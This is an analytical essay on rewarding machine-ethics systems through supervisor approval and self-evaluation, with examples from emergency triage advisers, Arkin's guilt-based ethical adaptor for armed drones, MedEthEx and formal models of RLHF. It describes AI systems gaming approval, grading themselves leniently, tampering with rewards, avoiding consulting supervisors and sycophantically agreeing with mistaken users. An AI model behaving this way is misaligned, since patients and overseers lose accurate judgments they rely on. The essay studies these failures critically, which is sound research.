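# Supervisor approval and self-evaluation as the reward for a machine's ethical decisions

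## What it means to reward a machine for ethical decisions

Some computer systems make or recommend decisions that set one person's interests against another's, such as which patient a hospital treats first, who receives a donated kidney, or whether a weapon fires. Machine ethics is the study of how to make such systems behave ethically. Designers can write rules into the program or let the system learn from judgments of its decisions. Those judgments may come from a supervisor, the person the system serves (such as a doctor or a military commander), or from self-evaluation, the system's own assessment of what it did. A favourable judgment becomes a number called the reward, and training changes the system to collect as much reward as possible.

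This kind of training is appealing because nobody has to define a good decision in advance. The worry is that it increases approval, and people sometimes approve of the wrong thing.

### A triage adviser

Triage means sorting patients by urgency when they reach an emergency department. Many hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, a written five-level scale. Under the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook 5th Edition*, staff first assess how stable patients are and how likely they are to deteriorate, then sort the stable patients by the resources they will need.

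A triage system could read a new patient's complaint, vital signs and history and recommend a level of urgency from 1 (treat at once) to 5 (can wait). Similar systems exist. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention to use AI-augmented triage systems* is a survey of nurses in nine Shanghai emergency departments, all of which were using one by the summer of 2025. Such a system could be trained further on doctors' verdicts. A doctor would rate each recommendation, or pick the better of two for the same patient.

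The recommendation matters ethically because beds and staff are scarce. If the adviser undertriages a man with an early heart attack by putting him at level 3, he may deteriorate in the waiting room. If it overtriages a patient with a sprained ankle by putting him at level 2, he comes to no harm, but the department spends staff and space on him and becomes more crowded. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning Compared With Conventional Triage*, a 2026 review, lists this as the harm of overtriage. It affects someone else in the queue, whom the doctor may not be thinking about when rating the recommendation.

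### From ratings to a policy

A policy is the rule by which a system picks an action in each situation: here, a level for each patient. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The system tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions that brought more. (A hospital would presumably do the trying-out on recorded or simulated patients.) In the standard notation, which Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, apply to ethical problems, the aim is a policy that makes

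$$\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

as large as possible on average. Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum over time matters in triage, since a bed filled now is unavailable to whoever arrives in ten minutes.

Learning by trial and error requires far more ratings than any doctor can supply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem with a reward model, a second learned system that predicts which behaviour a human judge would prefer and supplies the reward in the judge's place. While the policy acts and learns from the predicted rewards, a person compares pairs of clips of its behaviour, and the reward model adjusts to fit the comparisons collected so far. In experiments on video games and simulated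 robots, the clips lasted one to two seconds, people took three to five seconds over each comparison, and the feedback covered less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

To get from choices to scores they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write $r(x,a)$ for the score that the reward model gives to recommendation $a$ for patient $x$. The predicted probability that the doctor prefers $a$ to $b$ is

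$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}}$$

Suppose that for a patient with chest pain the model scores "level 2" at 1.5 and "level 3" at 0.5. It then predicts that the doctor will choose level 2 with probability 0.73. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the doctor's actual choice, so it is about 0.31 if the doctor picks level 2 and 1.31 if the doctor picks level 3. Over thousands of comparisons, training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty.

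The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. A recommendation can therefore win every comparison by being the less bad of two bad options. The formula also has no term for what happened to the patient. If doctors tend to rate patients who complain loudly as more urgent than they are, the reward model fits that tendency exactly as it would fit a sound medical judgment. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted probability at 95%. This assumption accounts for random mistakes but not for consistent bias.

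### What the doctor, the commander and the system can see

A doctor in the emergency department can ask further questions and see things that no record holds, such as a patient's colour or a relative's alarm. But triage nurses have only three to five minutes to put together the complaint, vital signs and history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications in triage*, and a doctor who rates the adviser on the spot knows little more than the nurses do about how the case will end. A doctor who rates it the next morning knows the outcome, and a reasonable level 3 then looks like a blunder if the patient has collapsed. Doctors also have their own interests, including their workload, the risk of a complaint and the patients they like.

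A commander usually judges the machine's decision from a distance, through sensors and reports. The commander may judge it before the weapon fires, perhaps with only seconds to spare, or in a review afterwards, when some of what happened on the ground can no longer be established. The commander wants the mission to succeed and the unit to come home. The people the weapon may hit have the most at stake, but they have no part in rating the decision.

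A system can evaluate every decision it makes immediately and at little expense. The roboticist Ronald Arkin devised an early design of this kind, the ethical adaptor, for armed robots. The weakness of self-evaluation is that the system judges a decision using the same information it used to make it. If a patient's chart omits jaw pain, both the recommendation and the system's later evaluation of it will miss that symptom. Measured consequences add new information, but they arrive late and cover only the option taken, since nobody observes how the same patient would have fared under another option. A system has no career to protect, but when its own evaluation determines its reward, it can get more reward by judging itself leniently.

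### The case for learning from approval

Ethical requirements are hard to write down in full. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a system that robs a pharmacy to fetch a drug because its designers rewarded getting the drug and attached no penalty to theft. Designers could add penalties one at a time, but listing every ethically relevant situation takes a lot of work, if it is possible at all, and a judgment that held in one situation may not hold when circumstances change.

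General principles are not much more help. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes problems with several of them. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm, so they give no answer when the robot can stop an attacker only by hurting him. The usual principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice) allow for exceptions, but their terms are too vague to program, and they conflict without any ranking to decide between them. The triage rule "sickest first" has similar problems, because it doesn't specify how much extra risk to one patient justifies an extra hour's wait for six others.

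Experts can often recognise what they cannot define. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without writing a formula for a backflip. They used 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. On one driving game, training on human judgments beat training on the game's own score, because the judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. This is good evidence for the method, but a backflip can be judged from a two-second clip. On another game, Qbert, the system trained on real human feedback never got past the first level, and the researchers suspect that short clips of the game are confusing to judge. Triage looks more like Qbert, since the merits of a decision may show only hours later and in another ward.

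Another argument is that doctors are accountable for their patients and commanders for the use of force, so it seems proper for their judgment, rather than a programmer's, to shape the system. This argument concerns their authority to decide and doesn't show that they decide well. Even their authority is open to question. Many people surveyed by Sinnott-Armstrong, Skorburg and their team thought that transplant centres should consider a patient's dependents or record of violent crime, factors outside the medical criteria that centres now use in most kidney exchanges.

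Researchers have used this approach about as often as the alternatives. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed papers published before January 2024 and placed thirteen under "human expert values", compared with roughly a dozen each for systems based on consequences and systems based on rules.

### Approval and the right decision

Approval can be treated as evidence of what is right, as Abel and colleagues do. In their model there is one true ethical standard, which the system cannot observe, and it updates its beliefs about that standard from people's reactions. Such a system has a reason to consult the doctor before acting whenever the answer could change what it does. But its designers must specify how people's reactions relate to the standard, and what the system learns depends heavily on that choice. If they assume that doctors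 err only at random, the system will learn a prejudice that doctors share as part of the standard.

The same paper addresses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 argument that a sufficiently intelligent learner would cheat by altering its own reward signal. Abel and colleagues reply that this holds only for a system that maximises the rewards it observes. A system that knows its reward function judges every plan by that function, including any plan to change it, so it gains nothing by the change. The reply seems right for a system whose designers can state the function, but the triage adviser exists because nobody can state it. A reward model can replace the missing function, but picking the highest-scoring recommendation favours whatever the model overrates, so the policy follows the model's errors as well as its correct judgements.

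The ideal observer view, which Roderick Firth set out in 1952, defines ethical terms by how an ideal observer would react. As Kawall (2006) explains in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, the observer's approval makes an act right, rather than being evidence that it was right already. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, list the qualities of Firth's observer: he knows all the non-ethical facts, can picture them all at once, has no stake in the matter, feels no distorting passion, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal person. If the doctor who rates the adviser were like that, the doctor's approval would settle what is right, and a system that truly maximised it could not go wrong.

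No doctor is like Firth's ideal observer. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a transplant surgeon whose hospital woke him at 3 a.m. to choose which of his patients would get a dead donor's kidney. He had only a few minutes, couldn't look at the charts, and presumably liked some patients better than others. Ethics committees have more time, but their members rarely read everything, and they listen to some colleagues more than others and can fall into groupthink. Firth said that any plausible account of his observer would be "a partial description of God", which Ben-Moshe quotes in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* as a sign that the theory is too demanding.

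Kawall replies that people do not need to be ideal observers so long as they can reliably predict what one would approve, much as a zoologist can predict a bat's behaviour without having echolocation. This is surely correct in easy cases, since nobody needs omniscience to see that a stopped heart should be treated before a sprained ankle. But Kawall grants that in some complex situations people lack crucial knowledge and their judgments will be flawed, which is when a hospital would most want an adviser.

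In the eighteenth century, Adam Smith noticed the gap between receiving praise and deserving it. On Ben-Moshe's reading, Smith thought people learn that the actual spectators of their conduct are often ill-informed or have a personal stake. Because people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, they begin to imagine an impartial spectator instead. A system that learns only from ratings receives praise without a separate signal for whether it deserved it. One could try to supply that signal as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose, by predicting what the surgeon would say if he were informed, rested and impartial, though the predictions would still have to start from the judgments of ordinary people.

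Even someone who rejects Firth's theory can need a standard that does not depend on the rating being tested. Triage has at least two, the written scale and what happens to patients. They are connected, as *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* notes that established scales predict admission, use of resources and death. Both are open to dispute. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports undertriage rates from 2% to 17.2% across studies, and the lowest may partly reflect a stricter definition that was limited to harm. Other evaluations have no independent standard. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* reports agreement rates of 76% to 92% between automated recommendations and expert nurses, but a system that copied the nurses' mistakes would score well on that measure.

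Training on approval could fail in three ways that researchers can test. The first is gaming, where the adviser raises its ratings without helping patients, for instance by wording a doubtful recommendation very confidently. The second is inconsistency in the ratings. One doctor may judge the same case differently at noon and at 3 a.m., and a second doctor may disagree with both judgments. The third is gradual drift, where the adviser moves towards what the doctor likes to see, or the doctor gets used to its recommendations and moves towards them, and both end up further from the right decision.

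## Prototype systems that learn from criticism and self-assessment

Arkin and Ulam's ethical adaptor adds up an armed robot's apparent mistakes during a mission and takes away its weapons as the total, which they call "guilt", grows (*An ethical adaptor*, 2009). A system can only game its score if it gains something from a better one, and this design gives the robot almost nothing to gain.

The adaptor was part of a project for the US Army Research Office. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" that keeps a robot within the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may fire.

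### How the guilt builds up

Guilt can rise because operators or other friendly personnel criticise what the robot did. It can also rise through self-assessment, which runs every time the robot fires. The robot estimates the damage it caused, using its own sensors and reports from troops on the ground, and compares this with the damage it forecast before firing. If the actual damage exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, guilt goes up. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, give the amount as

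$$\text{guilt} = a(\beta - \theta), \qquad \beta = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \sigma_k \beta_k + \tau$$

Each $\beta_k$ measures one type of harm from the strike, and $\sigma_k$ is the weight the designers give it. The term $\tau$ stands for criticism from the operator. The threshold $\theta$ is set for the robot before the mission, and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the result on more important missions.

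Arkin's team took its guilt formula from a psychological model that Smits and De Boeck published in 2003, which predicts how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. The team treated the result as an amount of guilt instead of a probability, though they note that the word refers only to a variable and that the robot feels nothing. Psychologists can check a predicted probability against how often people report feeling guilty, but there is no such check for an amount of guilt in a robot, so a value of 50 means only what the designers program to happen at that level.

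The robot loses the use of its weapons as its guilt rises. The designers sort the weapons into classes by destructive power and give each class a guilt threshold, with the lowest thresholds for the most destructive weapons. When guilt passes a threshold, the weapons in that class stop working for the rest of the mission. When guilt reaches its maximum, all the weapons stop working. Guilt cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

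### The published case

Arkin's team tested the adaptor in a simulator. An unmanned rotorcraft patrols between two kill zones, areas where it has orders to attack enemy fighters. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun, each treated as a separate weapon class. The maximum guilt value is 100.

In the first kill zone, the aircraft drops a bomb on an enemy unit after forecasting no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Nearby troops then discover that the bomb killed two noncombatants, and the aircraft's sensors show a badly damaged civilian building. The adaptor scores the strike as follows.

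| Harm | Weight | Amount | Weight × amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allows | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The amounts in the last two rows are sizes of error, not counts of people or buildings. Arkin and colleagues treat the forecast as one step too low on each, which is why two deaths appear as a 1 in the third row. The mission has medium importance, so $a$ is 0.75, and the threshold and the operator's criticism play no part. The guilt is therefore

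$$0.75 \times (2 \times 1 + 1 \times 50 + 1 \times 25) = 57.75$$

The guilt level is now above the threshold for bombs, so the adaptor disables them and the aircraft flies on. In the second kill zone it has to use its missiles, which again cause more noncombatant casualties than it forecast. Guilt reaches the maximum, and the adaptor disables the remaining weapons. The aircraft can still do reconnaissance, but it cannot fire again until an operator overrides the adaptor or people review the mission after it returns.

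The second strike must have added at least 42.25. With these weights, and no further excess damage to buildings, a casualty forecast one step too low would add that much only if the missiles killed or injured seven noncombatants. A forecast two steps too low would be enough regardless of how many they killed or injured.

The aircraft forecast too little damage both times. The adaptor restricts it to smaller weapons, but nothing in the prototype corrects the forecasts. The design includes a review after the mission that could add new prohibitions for later missions, but Arkin and colleagues had not yet built it. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) requires that any such change take effect between missions and that the operator see it before the robot goes out again. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* uses the term "machine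 guilt" for something more ambitious, an internal state that prompts a robot to revise how it represents the world so that it does not repeat the mistake.

Arkin's team chose the weights arbitrarily and calls the prototype only a proof of concept. The simulation shows that the software can detect a gap between forecast and actual damage, convert it into a number and shut down weapons in the intended order. It can't show that the numbers are sensible, and the outcome depends on them. If unforeseen casualties had a weight of 10 instead of 50, two strikes like the first would have left guilt at 55.5 and the aircraft would still have been armed. The simulation also can't show that the adaptor saves lives, which would take many missions with and without it, using sensors that make realistic errors. Because the case includes no criticism from an operator, it tests only self-assessment and not learning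 from a supervisor.

### Surprise and harm

Nearly all of the 57.75 comes from the mistaken forecast. Suppose the aircraft had forecast casualties and damage to buildings one step higher, and had then done exactly the same harm. The errors in the last two rows of the table become zero, and the guilt is

$$0.75 \times (2 \times 1 + 0 \times 50 + 0 \times 25) = 1.5$$

This recalculation is an inference from the published formula, and Arkin's team reports no such run. It may overstate the guilt, because self-assessment adds guilt only when damage exceeds the forecast. At 1.5 per strike, the aircraft could carry out 66 such strikes before the 67th took its guilt past 100, and it would by then have killed 134 noncombatants. The adaptor mainly penalises unexpected damage, and Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* similarly describes its purpose as a response to "unexpectedly high levels of battle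 damage".

A higher forecast might also have prevented the strike. A separate component, the ethical governor, checks every attack before the weapon fires and blocks it if the forecast damage is out of proportion to the target's importance. The governor and the adaptor use the same forecast, so a robot that always forecast heavy damage would avoid guilt, but the governor would often block its attacks.

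One reason to divide the work this way is that the laws of war allow some foreseen harm to civilians if it is unintended and proportionate, and Arkin and colleagues hold that guilt should come only from unintended effects. If the governor weighs the harm correctly beforehand, a strike that goes as forecast contains no mistake to learn from. But if the governor is too permissive, the adaptor will not reveal it, because the robot assesses damage by the governor's standard, however accurately it measures that damage. Every strike would match its forecast, guilt would stay near zero, and civilians would keep dying at the rate the governor allows.

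### The commander's influence

The factor $a$ is 1 on a mission of low military necessity, 0.75 on a medium one and 0.5 on a high one. The same first strike would produce guilt of 77, 57.75 or 38.5. Disarming the robot would take two such strikes on a low- or medium-necessity mission and three on a high-necessity one. Necessity also determines how much harm counts as excessive, so a high rating reduces guilt twice.

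The rating of a mission's importance presumably comes from the commander, who wants the mission to succeed. Arkin and colleagues also let the designer or commander set the maximum. A commander whose robot keeps losing the use of its bombs could rate the next mission as more important or raise the maximum, and the adaptor would then allow more harm without any change in the robot. Even an operator's criticism counts for less on a more important mission, because the formula scales it down by the same factor. A rebuke scored at 40 adds 30 on a medium mission and 20 on a high one.

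The only weight that scaling doesn't change is the one for friendly casualties, because it is infinite. A single friendly casualty therefore disarms the robot on any mission, while a noncombatant casualty that the robot foresaw adds at most 1. These numbers are also placeholders, but they show how easily a designer can build one side's interests into a calculation that looks neutral.

An operator can also override the software, but Arkin, Wagner and Duncan make it much harder to permit fire than to stop it. Two people, ideally the operator and a direct superior, must each send a coded authorisation to allow an attack that the software forbids. The operator first has to read and acknowledge every rule the attack would break, and the system immediately notifies higher authorities. A single operator can use the console to stop a permitted attack at once. The designers say it may be wise to leave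 out the power to permit fire, so that the system can err only towards not firing.

In their logic for combining the signals, an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Read literally, this rule lets the weapon fire if an operator overrides the governor to stop an attack and the governor then withdraws its own permission, because the two refusals cancel out. A real system would have to treat an order to stop as final.

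Arkin's survey for the Army project suggests some support for limits that a commander cannot easily lift. In the survey, 59% of participants thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who already liked robots, so the figure is weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

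### Why guilt is harder to game than a reward

Guilt leaves much less to exploit than approval does. No strike can lower it, so the robot cannot offset a reckless strike with ten clean ones. Guilt can only remove options, so a miscalculation may take away weapons the robot should have kept or fail to take away ones it should have lost, but it never gives the robot a new weapon.

The prototype also doesn't choose its actions to keep guilt low, whereas a language model trained on its own grades changes its behaviour to earn better ones. Training the robot to complete missions would weaken this protection. A mission is harder without bombs, so training would favour any habit that kept guilt down, such as leaving before the sensors could record the damage. Arkin and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might one day set some of the adaptor's parameters. If that training rewarded successful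 missions, the adaptor could learn to be lenient.

A drawback of this kind of safety is that if troops report two deaths and later find that both people survived, the robot's guilt level stays the same and it does not regain the weapons it lost. That may be acceptable for an armed robot, since holding fire is often the safer mistake, though not when the robot is defending people under attack. Arkin and Ulam believe that their method could extend to the care of elderly people, but it looks less suitable there, because a care robot that stopped lifting patients after a complaint could leave someone on the floor. The method's suitability for the triage adviser is somewhere in between. If the adviser could no longer recommend low urgency after badly underestimating a patient's urgency, fewer patients would deteriorate in the waiting room, but the department would fill with patients rated more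 urgent than they were.

### Learning a rule from ethicists' verdicts

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a medical ethics adviser that learned from expert judgments and has no score to maximise. It was designed for one dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal.

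Each option gets a score from -2 (serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) on each of three duties: preventing harm, improving the patient's quality of life, and respecting the patient's autonomy. The harm at stake can be absent, moderate or severe, the benefit can be absent, moderate or large, and the patient's refusal may or may not be fully autonomous, which gives 18 possible cases.

MedEthEx trained on four of them:

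- A man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The worker should accept.
- A patient refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe. The worker should accept, since little is at stake.
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer. The worker should try again.
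- A patient refuses simple surgery for a disfiguring growth, and the doctor believes that depression is the reason. The worker should try again.

The verdicts followed the intuitions of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and of the project's ethicist. The learning method, inductive logic programming, searches for logical conditions that hold for every correct verdict but for none of those verdicts when reversed. In the cancer case, trying again scores +1 on harm, +1 on benefit and -1 on autonomy, and accepting scores the opposite on each. Trying again is therefore ahead by 2 on both harm and benefit, and behind by 2 on autonomy. From this the program learned to prefer an option that is ahead by at least 1 on harm and behind by no more than 2 on autonomy, whatever the benefit.

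The system learned four such conditions. Under them, the worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or lose a large benefit. Anderson and colleagues report that this rule covers the other 14 cases. That result is modest, because the refusal is fully autonomous in half of the 18 cases, and the condition learned from the religious patient's case settles all of those. Under the learned conditions, the worker should challenge the refusal in seven of the other nine cases and accept it in two.

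The only test of the rule is whether ethicists find it plausible, so expert approval is both the training signal and the standard for judging the result. The same team had earlier written JEREMY, a program that adds up the pleasure and displeasure each action would cause, and moved on from it largely because most ethicists think that kind of theory conflicts with intuition. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the newer system can learn only where experts agree.

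MedEthEx has an advantage over a reward model because its rule fits in a sentence, so an ethicist who disagrees can see what to change. Its weak point is the scoring. Somebody has to decide whether a refusal is fully autonomous, which is often what the dispute is about, and a doctor who already knows which answer he wants can adjust the score to get it. If he regards the religious patient's belief as an irrational fear and lowers the autonomy score by one point, the advice changes from accepting the refusal to challenging it, because severe harm is at stake.

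### Treating ethical preferences as hidden facts

Abel and colleagues object that MedEthEx must be given its duties in advance, accepts only neatly described dilemmas and isn't part of a system that acts. Their own model treats people's reactions as evidence of a hidden ethical standard. It is a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the system has to infer relevant facts it can't observe directly.

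They illustrate this with a deliberately absurd problem from Stuart Armstrong. A system believes there is a 50% chance that baking cakes is ethical and a 50% chance that killing people is. It can bake one cake, which is worth 1 if baking is ethical; kill three people, which is worth 3 if killing is ethical; or ask a companion which is ethical before acting. The wrong choice is worth 0. Without asking, baking is worth 0.5 on average and killing is worth 1.5. The system asks first because it will then always choose correctly, which raises the average to 2.

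Armstrong had worried that a system in this position might avoid asking. If its goal is a mixture of the possible preferences, weighted by how likely each seems, an answer changes the goal, and the system may do better on its present goal by not asking. In Abel and colleagues' version, an answer changes only the system's beliefs about a fixed goal, so it cannot make its task easier by staying ignorant.

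The result depends on the generous assumptions that asking carries no penalty and that the companion is always right and truthful. If there is nobody to ask, the system kills, since 1.5 is more than 0.5. It also kills if the companion answers "killing", so treating approval as evidence gives it no protection from a supervisor who is wrong.

In Abel and colleagues' other example, a robot has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. It can take a short route, where a fire would probably destroy it, or a long one, where the object has a 5% chance of burning. The robot doesn't know whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot, and it loses half a point for asking. Abel and colleagues conclude that if there is a fire, the robot should ask.

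Their own figures support this only for some of the robot's beliefs about the owner's preference. During a fire, the designers value the long route at 5.7 whatever the owner prefers. Asking and then choosing the best route is worth at most 5.2 if the owner prefers the robot and 6.0 if the owner prefers the object. If the robot thinks the two equally likely, asking averages 5.6, so it should take the long route. Asking is better only if the robot is more than 62.5% sure that the owner prefers the object. The 5.7 also seems to omit the model's 10-point penalty for a burnt object. With the penalty included, the long route is worth 5.2 and asking at even odds is worth 5.35, so the robot should ask. A difference of a few tenths of a point, in values the designers made up, can therefore decide whether the robot consults its owner.

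Abel and colleagues list two further open problems that a hospital would face. Finding the best policy in such a model takes too much computation for all but small problems, so a real system would have to approximate. Supervisors also disagree with each other. The hospital could make one person responsible for teaching the system, or it could combine everyone's preferences, which requires deciding how much each person's count. In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) describe research on a related conflict, where different ethical theories imply different actions for the same robot.

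### Prohibitions outside the learning

A ban on killing would rule out the worst answer in Armstrong's problem before the system compared any values. The ethical governor, which sits between the robot's control software and its weapons, works this way. Its rules stay the same however the robot performs during a mission.

When the control software orders an attack, the governor turns what the robot perceives into plain logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It first tests these against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack and reports the prohibition to the commander. If none does, it checks whether the rules of engagement require an attack, since Arkin's team does not let the robot fire merely because firing is permissible. Finally, it searches for a combination of weapon and firing position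 that would destroy the target with as little other damage as possible, and blocks the attack if no combination is proportionate.

Arkin and colleagues tested the governor on a scenario loosely based on a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the simulation, a drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral inside a kill zone, and the control software orders an attack. The governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. This matches the human commanders' decision, but it is only weak evidence of good judgment because the designers had written a rule that fits the case and the simulator gave the drone the cemetery's location.

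The same arrangement can surround a system that learns. Neufeld and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Ethical Goals over Reinforcement-Learning Policies*, add what they call a normative supervisor to a system trained by reinforcement learning. The trained policy still ranks the actions, while a separate module checks them against written norms. (This supervisor is software and has nothing to do with the doctor or commander.)

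A large enough benefit can outweigh a penalty inside the reward, but not a prohibition kept outside it. The adaptor's designers tried to get the same effect within a sum by giving friendly casualties infinite weight. Ratings also do not alter such a prohibition, so a doctor or commander who keeps approving of bad decisions cannot gradually weaken it.

A prohibition still depends on what the system perceives. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* points out that errors in perception can lead to unethical behaviour because the system's ethical reasoning then works from incorrect inputs. Arkin and colleagues assume that a robot can reliably tell fighters from civilians, though they admit that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations. In the rotorcraft's mission, both strikes went ahead on forecasts that were too low. *Communications of the ACM* reported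 that it was unclear when, if ever, the US Defense Department intended to use Arkin's system.

Prohibitions also cover only what someone thought to write down. A hospital could forbid its triage adviser to put anyone with chest pain at level 5, and doctors' approval could not override that rule. But the adviser would still have to choose among the other four levels, and it could learn to recommend whichever one doctors like to see.

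## Formal results on maximising approval

Formal models leave out almost everything about a real hospital, but they show which assumption causes each failure, and so what a remedy would have to change.

### Choosing the best-rated advice

When a doctor approves of the triage adviser's advice, part of the approval reflects its moral value, meaning how good it is for the patient and for everyone else in the queue. The rest comes from features that please the doctor and help nobody, such as confident wording. Write approval as $A = V + P$, where $V$ is the moral value and $P$ is the pleasing component, both measured from their averages. Assume that the two are independent, that both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and that $P$ has twice the standard deviation of $V$. The value to expect behind an approval score of $a$ is then

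$$E[V \mid A=a] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_P^2}\,a = \frac{1}{1+2^2}\,a = \frac{a}{5}$$

Only a fifth of any excess approval is real value. The share depends on the variances, and the error in approval has four times the variance of real value because its standard deviation is twice as large.

Suppose the adviser drafts 100 versions of its advice for one patient, each with a level of urgency, reasons and a plan for the wait, and shows the doctor the one with the highest approval score. Suppose also that value, $V$, has a standard deviation of 1. On average, the chosen draft scores 5.6 above the mean on approval, of which 1.1 is value and 4.5 is the pleasing component. Choosing by value directly would gain 2.5 in value. With 1,000 drafts, the approval gain rises to 7.2 and the value gain to 1.4. Under these assumptions, patients benefit when the adviser chooses from more drafts,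 but approval rises five times as much as value.

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. With normal distributions the law holds only in a mild form, since approval overstates value but remains a useful guide to it. The effect is much stronger when the pleasing component has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. The last column below keeps the standard deviation of $P$ at 2 but gives it the heavy-tailed shape of Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

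| Approval above average | Expected value, normal $P$ | Expected value, heavy-tailed $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

In the heavy-tailed case, once ratings are high enough, higher-rated advice is worse. When $P$ is normal, a draft is so unlikely to score 10 by pleasing alone that some real value probably contributed. When $P$ has heavy tails, an extremely pleasing draft can reach that score without any real value, so the score carries almost no information about value. High scores are also more common with heavy tails, where about one draft in 600 reaches 10, compared with one in 260,000 when $P$ is normal.

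Which case applies depends on where the approval comes from. A doctor who rates advice from 1 to 5 cannot give an extreme score. A reward model's scores usually have no ceiling, and the model may badly overrate odd wording that no doctor ever judged, so heavy-tailed errors are more plausible. If real value has a heavier tail than the error, the highest scores are instead the most trustworthy.

The obvious remedy is weaker optimisation, such as fewer drafts or an earlier end to training. In the normal case this reduces value, and going from 100 drafts to 10 cuts the expected gain from 1.1 to 0.7. With heavy tails it helps, because beyond some point more selection lowers value, and experimenters have measured such overoptimisation in trained systems. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a gentler form of selection called quantilisation,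 which picks at random from the top-scoring options instead of always taking the highest. Suppose ten of 1,000 drafts exploit a flaw in the reward model and take the top ten places. An adviser that maximises the score always shows the doctor one of those ten, while one that picks at random from the top 100 does so a tenth of the time. Everitt and colleagues point out that this works when good options greatly outnumber flawed ones. It would be little use for a patient with only one good option.

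### When agreement is what pleases

Agreeing with the judge is the pleasing feature that theorists have examined most closely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes a system agree more often with a mistaken user. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that Christiano and colleagues used for the backflips.)

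They idealise training as a reweighting of what the system already does. Training multiplies the probability of each possible response by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Let $p$ be the share of responses that agreed with the user's mistake before training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average among correcting ones. The share that agree after training is

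$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement therefore increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose a doctor has written "probably indigestion" in the notes of a patient who is having a heart attack. Before training, the adviser agrees with such a note 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement half a point higher than correction. After training, the adviser agrees 54% of the time at $\beta = 2$ and 76% at $\beta = 4$. An adviser that had agreed only 1% of the time before training would agree 3% and 7% of the time. A system that is already confident of the right answer is therefore much safer to train on flawed approval, at least for moderate amounts of training.

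A trainer cannot rule out amplification by checking that correction earns more on average, because $e^{\beta r}$ gives huge weight to a few very high rewards. Suppose every correcting response earns 1, while 95% of agreeing responses earn 0 and the other 5%, which are beautifully phrased, earn 4. Agreement then earns 0.2 on average. Weak training ($\beta = 0.5$) lowers the adviser's agreement from 30% to 26%, but strong training ($\beta = 2$) raises it to 90%. A hospital that tested the method with a short training run would wrongly expect a long run to reduce agreement too.

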